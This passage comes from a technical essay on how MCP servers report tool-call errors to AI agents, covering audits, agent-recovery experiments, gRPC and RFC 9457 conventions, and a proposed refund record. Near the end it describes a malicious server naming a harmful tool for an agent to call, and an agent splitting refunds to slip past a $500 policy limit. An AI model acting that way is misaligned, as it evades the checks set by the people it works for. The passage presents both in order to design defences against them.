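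### What a program can learn from a failure

Mehan audited 21 failures on ten MCP servers and found that typed fields reveal much less than prose. Mehan splits "actionable" into six separate questions, and a result can contain the answer to any one of them without the others. For example, a rate-limit error might include the wait time but not a corrected request.

| What the result lets the reader do | Typed fields only | With the prose |
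|---|---|---|
| Detect that the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| Choose a broad policy, such as fixing the request, signing in, waiting or stopping | 8 | 19 |
| Identify the specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Identify the target, such as the faulty parameter or credential | 0 | 18 |
| Carry out a repair without guessing or looking anything up | 0 | 0 |
| Know the replay conditions: when a repeat is safe and what has already changed | 0 | 0 |

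The eight results that allowed a broad policy were all protocol errors with the code −32602 (invalid parameters), from which a program could infer that it should fix the request. But the code didn't show what to fix, because five of the requests named a tool that didn't exist and three had bad arguments. Ten more results had `isError` set, which showed only that the request had failed, and the other three looked like successes.

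The zeros in the last two rows are partly due to Mehan's choice of failures, which left out timeouts and half-finished operations to avoid doing harm. A server might describe those failures better. Of the 21 failures, 20 were requests for non-existent tools or with bad arguments, and the other was a failed login. Mehan also did all the coding alone. The zeros for typed fields are more reliable, because the July 2026 version of MCP has no standard fields for a failed tool call's cause, its target or whether the call is safe to repeat.

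The servers' source code also relied on text. Mehan found 12 places in ten projects where a server builds an error result, and all 12 put the explanation in text. Five of them wrote structured data inside the text, which helps only programs written for that server's private format.

Mehan then tested whether a clearer label would help two small models, Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion). Each model saw every failure five times in each of four versions and chose a policy each time, making 105 decisions per version. With the original message, Llama chose the preferred policy 42 times and Qwen 6 times. Adding a code for the cause didn't help, as Llama then chose the preferred policy 39 times and Qwen 5 times.

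Stating the recommended action did help. Llama got 95 right when the action was in a structured field and 105 when it was in a sentence. Qwen got 39 and 30 right, so it still chose wrongly most of the time. These versions include the answer, so they test whether a model follows advice.

An ordinary program that looked up the policy for each cause code in a table got all 21 right, which was guaranteed because Mehan wrote the table for those codes. A cause code can therefore be useful to a program even if a small model does not use it. Larger models may use codes better, but Mehan did not test any.

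### Advice written for somebody with a terminal

If stated actions help, servers should state them, but only ones the reader can take. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 of the most popular MCP servers on GitHub. Coding agents labelled the messages using written rules. Of the 949 messages that recommended a next step, 477 recommended one that was right only for some callers, depending on things the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal.

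Messages about credentials were the worst. Of the 67 that gave a next step, 62 gave one that was to run a terminal command, change a configuration file or visit a web page. A developer can do all of these, but an agent in a chat application may only be able to call the server's tools. Of the 30 next steps for rate limits, 20 were to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

To measure the effect, Xu and Wu made tool calls fail in 168 tasks, 24 for each of seven kinds of failure. Five OpenAI models continued each task three times with each of six error messages, making 15,120 runs. The models could use only the task's own tools. A run counted as a recovery if everything was in the correct state at the end of the turn.

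When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the message hardly mattered, and average recovery stayed within four points of what a bare "Operation failed." achieved. The agent could see its own mistake. The wording mattered much more for three other failures:

| Message | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
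| Cause only | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and a vague step ("Please re-authorize", "Wait before retrying") | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and a step that names the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

For expired credentials, the error message told agents to run a terminal command, which they could not do. The instruction, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", was copied from a real server. The agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the same conversation. Most used it again when the message gave only the cause, but adding the instruction cut recovery from 82% to 45%.

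GPT-6 Astra lost the most, falling from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%. Astra ended 68 runs without a repair, and in 48 of them it left the repair to the user in its last message. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally. That fits how OpenAI and Anthropic describe their recent models, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and all five models came from one company. The small GPT-6 Luna also lost 26 points, more than GPT-5.5 did, so the effect doesn't depend only on capability.

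In the rate-limit column, a message that gave no information surprisingly led to far more recoveries than one that accurately stated the cause. Agents that didn't know about the limit tried again, and the simulated service accepted the second call at once. A real service would often reject an immediate retry, so the 59% is probably too high. The agents also had no clock and couldn't wait, which makes stopping a reasonable response to "rate limit reached".

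The permission column needs similar caution. In this test, logging in again restored the missing permission, so the agents that stopped counted as failures. If the denial had been a deliberate block, stopping would have been right.

Server developers can fix the advice by naming one of their own tools, which every caller can use. Agent developers, who can't rewrite other people's servers, can instead delete the advice before the model reads it. Xu and Wu did this with a one-sentence prompt to GPT-6 Luna, and recovery from expired credentials returned to 82% even when the original message had contained the terminal command. For rate limits, the same filter would remove the one step that worked. On 764 real messages in which the advised step could be separated from the cause, the filter removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548.

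### Separating the code from the explanation

Designers of web services dealt with a similar problem before agents existed. An HTTP status such as 403 can't tell a shopping program whether the customer has run out of credit or lacks an account. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, in *RFC 9457*, define a standard error format called Problem Details for this purpose. A reply with the status 403 could contain this error, adapted from one of their examples:

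```json
{
  "type": "https://shop.example/errors/no-credit",
  "title": "Not enough credit",
  "detail": "This item costs 50, but the account holds 30.",
  "balance": 30
}
```

Programs must identify the problem by its `type`, a web address that serves as a unique name. They should not extract information from `detail`, which is for people. The balance therefore appears both in the `detail` sentence and as a separate number that programs can use safely.

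Extra fields such as `balance` are called extensions, and programs must ignore any they don't recognise. This rule lets services add fields without breaking old programs, but it is the opposite of the health-record standard's rule for modifiers. If a payment service added the extension `"money_may_have_moved": true` to an existing error, an old program would ignore it and might charge the customer again. A new `type` would be safer, provided the program doesn't retry after errors it doesn't recognise.

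gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, has a fixed list of codes, each accompanied by a text description. Several of the codes in gRPC's *Status Codes* differ mainly in what the caller should do next:

| Code | Meaning for the caller |
|---|---|
| `UNAVAILABLE` | Retry this call after a delay, if it is safe to repeat |
| `ABORTED` | Start the larger operation again, for example from the first read |
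| `FAILED_PRECONDITION` | Don't retry until somebody has fixed the system's state |
| `PERMISSION_DENIED` | The caller may not do this |
| `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` | Something has run out, such as a quota or disk space |
| `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED` | Time ran out, but the operation may have succeeded |

Under gRPC's rules, a service must not use `PERMISSION_DENIED` for an exhausted quota, so a client can tell a block from this common kind of failure. Google's guidance lists `PERMISSION_DENIED` and `FAILED_PRECONDITION` among the codes that a program should never retry automatically. But gRPC lets a service return `NOT_FOUND` when it denies access to a whole class of users, for instance during the gradual release of a feature. An agent that receives this code may conclude that a file doesn't exist when the service has denied access to it. The code alone also doesn't settle whether a retry is safe. An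 older gRPC page explains that the same code can cover different cases, so each application has to choose which codes to retry.

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, now sends errors in the RFC 9457 format to agents that ask for them. It adds fields for the category of error, whether a retry can help, how long to wait and whether the site's owner needs to act. An intentional block comes with an instruction not to retry. In Cloudflare's comparison, a rate-limit error took 14,252 tokens as a web page and 256 as structured data.

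These fields can still conflict. One example in Cloudflare's *Error responses* is a timed-out connection with both `retryable` and `owner_action_required` set to true. Cloudflare's sample program, published when the format covered fewer errors, checks `retryable` first and never reaches the instruction to contact the owner. An agent that used this code without a retry limit could try again every two minutes, or 720 times a day. The sentence accompanying the fields avoids this problem by putting the steps in sequence: wait and retry, then, if the error persists, have the site's operator check the firewall.

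Cloudflare's error format has no field to show whether a request changed anything. It marks gateway timeouts (code 504) as retryable, although the website may have completed a purchase before the reply was lost. Even small changes to such a format can break programs that rely on it. When Cloudflare (2026) renamed `http_status` to `status` in one version, agents that read the old name needed updating.

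### Proposals for structured errors in MCP

In MCP, a tool that needs more information can reply with the type "input_required" and list the missing items, so that the client can collect them and try again. MCP has no comparable structured reply for completed calls that fail.

A proposal to add a structured error object to MCP (issue 3003) dates from 2 July 2026 and was still open when Mehan checked it on 26 August. Mehan also describes two formats that others have built on top of MCP. One, SERF, has categories, retry rules and an ordered list of actions, but its predicted improvement in recovery is still a hypothesis. The other, from the Ad Context Protocol, puts its own error object inside MCP's replies and comes with test cases. A client that supports one of these formats may connect to a server that doesn't use it.

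Private formats have also failed in MCP's own software. A tool can declare the structure of its normal output, and a client can check results against that declaration. bokelley reports in *fix(client): skip outputSchema validation when result is an error* that the TypeScript client applied this check to errors as well. A structured error doesn't match the structure declared for a normal result, such as a weather report or refund, so the client rejected it before the calling program could read it. The server half of the same library correctly skipped the check for errors.

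Mehan's proposal separates validated fields for software from an explanation for people and models. The prototype rejected 17 malformed or unsafe inputs and stopped each time, as intended. Nobody has yet tested whether two independently written programs would interpret the fields the same way.

### A record for a blocked refund

The shop's refund tool could return something like this, using field names that are not part of MCP:

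```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "structuredContent": {
    "format": "action-result/1",
    "request": "refund-4817",
    "outcome": "blocked",
    "decided_by": "refund_policy",
    "cause": "approval_required",
    "retry": "after_approval",
    "effects": "none",
    "effects_source": "payment_ledger",
    "next_tool": "request_approval"
  },
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Blocked by the refund policy. No money has moved. Call request_approval for refund-4817."
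  }]
}
```

The `request` field is the idempotency key, which the agent sends again after the manager approves. The service must then make a new decision instead of replaying its stored block. The `next_tool` field names a tool the agent can call, following the lesson from Xu and Wu.

The `outcome` field is compulsory and has six possible values, each of which calls for a different response:

- "done": continue with the task.
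- "partial": get the rest, using the counts of items returned and items available.
- "blocked": stop, or ask for approval if the record allows it.
- "failed": follow the `retry` field.
- "not_checked": the safety check gave no verdict and the service held the action, so somebody must repair the check.
- "unknown": find out what happened before doing anything else.

A program continues only if the record is valid, the outcome is "done" and `isError` is not true. On Mehan's profile, the record shows the failure, the policy, the cause and the replay conditions, and identifies the missing approval as the target. By design, it includes no complete repair, because a manager has to make the decision.

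The record deals with some forms of ambiguity better than others:

| Ambiguity | How the record helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning depends on the mode | "blocked" means the same for every tool and event | A later version of the format might change a meaning |
| A command shown as a state | `effects` comes from the payment ledger, not from the command | The ledger may not be up to date |
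| Silence | It can't help if it never arrives | The agent's own wrapper must create a record marked "unknown" |
| Reversed polarity | The outcome is a word that doesn't depend on a question | A careless program may read `isError: true` as good news |
| An overlooked qualifier | Without `outcome`, the record is invalid | A wrapper may pass on only the request and the amount |
| A success code around a denial | `isError` and `outcome` both show the block | A dashboard that counts HTTP errors will miss it |
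| A missing or unfamiliar value | The program stops | A new word for success would cause a false block |
| Partial data | Counts reveal the gap | The service may not know how many items exist |

The record repeats the outcome intentionally, so that if a wrapper removes the structured fields, the flag and the sentence still show that the refund did not go through. Repeated information can also disagree, as Nottingham and colleagues warn about the HTTP status and its optional copy in the error. A simple rule for this record is to follow the least permissive part. For example, if `isError` is missing but the outcome is "blocked", the agent stops.

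### Misused codes, bad advice and false labels

The record gives programmers more ways to make a mistake than `isError`, which has only two values and which they already forget to set. The record has six outcomes, several retry rules and several values for `effects`, and many combinations make no sense, such as an outcome of "done" with a retry of "after_approval". gRPC's designers had to write guidelines for choosing between `ABORTED`, `UNAVAILABLE` and `FAILED_PRECONDITION`, and an overworked programmer may not read them.

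The list of status values should be short. Under Heymann and Degani's test for displays, a new value is worth adding only if the consumer should act differently because of it. But a single flag is not enough, because the agent then has to guess whether a refund was blocked, failed or might have gone through. A library can reject impossible combinations of values when the server creates the record, so that the programmer sees the mistake before an agent does.

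Advice on what to do next is riskier than a description of what happened. An attacker who controls a server could name a harmful tool in `next_tool`, and an honest server can also suggest the wrong tool for a particular caller. The program around the model should check the suggestion against a list of tools the agent may use for that purpose. If the suggestion is bad, the program can drop it and still pass the outcome to the model.

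Precise explanations can also help an agent get around a block. If the message gave the $500 limit, an agent trying to finish its task might send two refunds of $400. The record above leaves out the limit, though an agent could find it by trial and error. A policy that adds up all refunds on the same order would block split refunds even if the agent had the exact rule.

A standard format doesn't ensure that a record is true. Suppose a programmer writes `"effects": "none"` in every error handler, including the one for timeouts. In the earlier example of 100 payments that timed out, 60 had gone through or would later. An agent that trusted the label and sent new requests with new keys would charge all 60 customers twice, and it would do so more confidently than if the label had been missing.

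Mehan therefore wants the client to treat the server's fields as claims and check them against its own records and permissions before acting. MCP already has a similar rule for servers' descriptions of their tools, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server. For the refund, `effects_source` shows where to look, and a program with access to the payment ledger can check it directly. The extra lookup would be wasted on a failed weather report but is worthwhile when it could prevent a second $800 refund.
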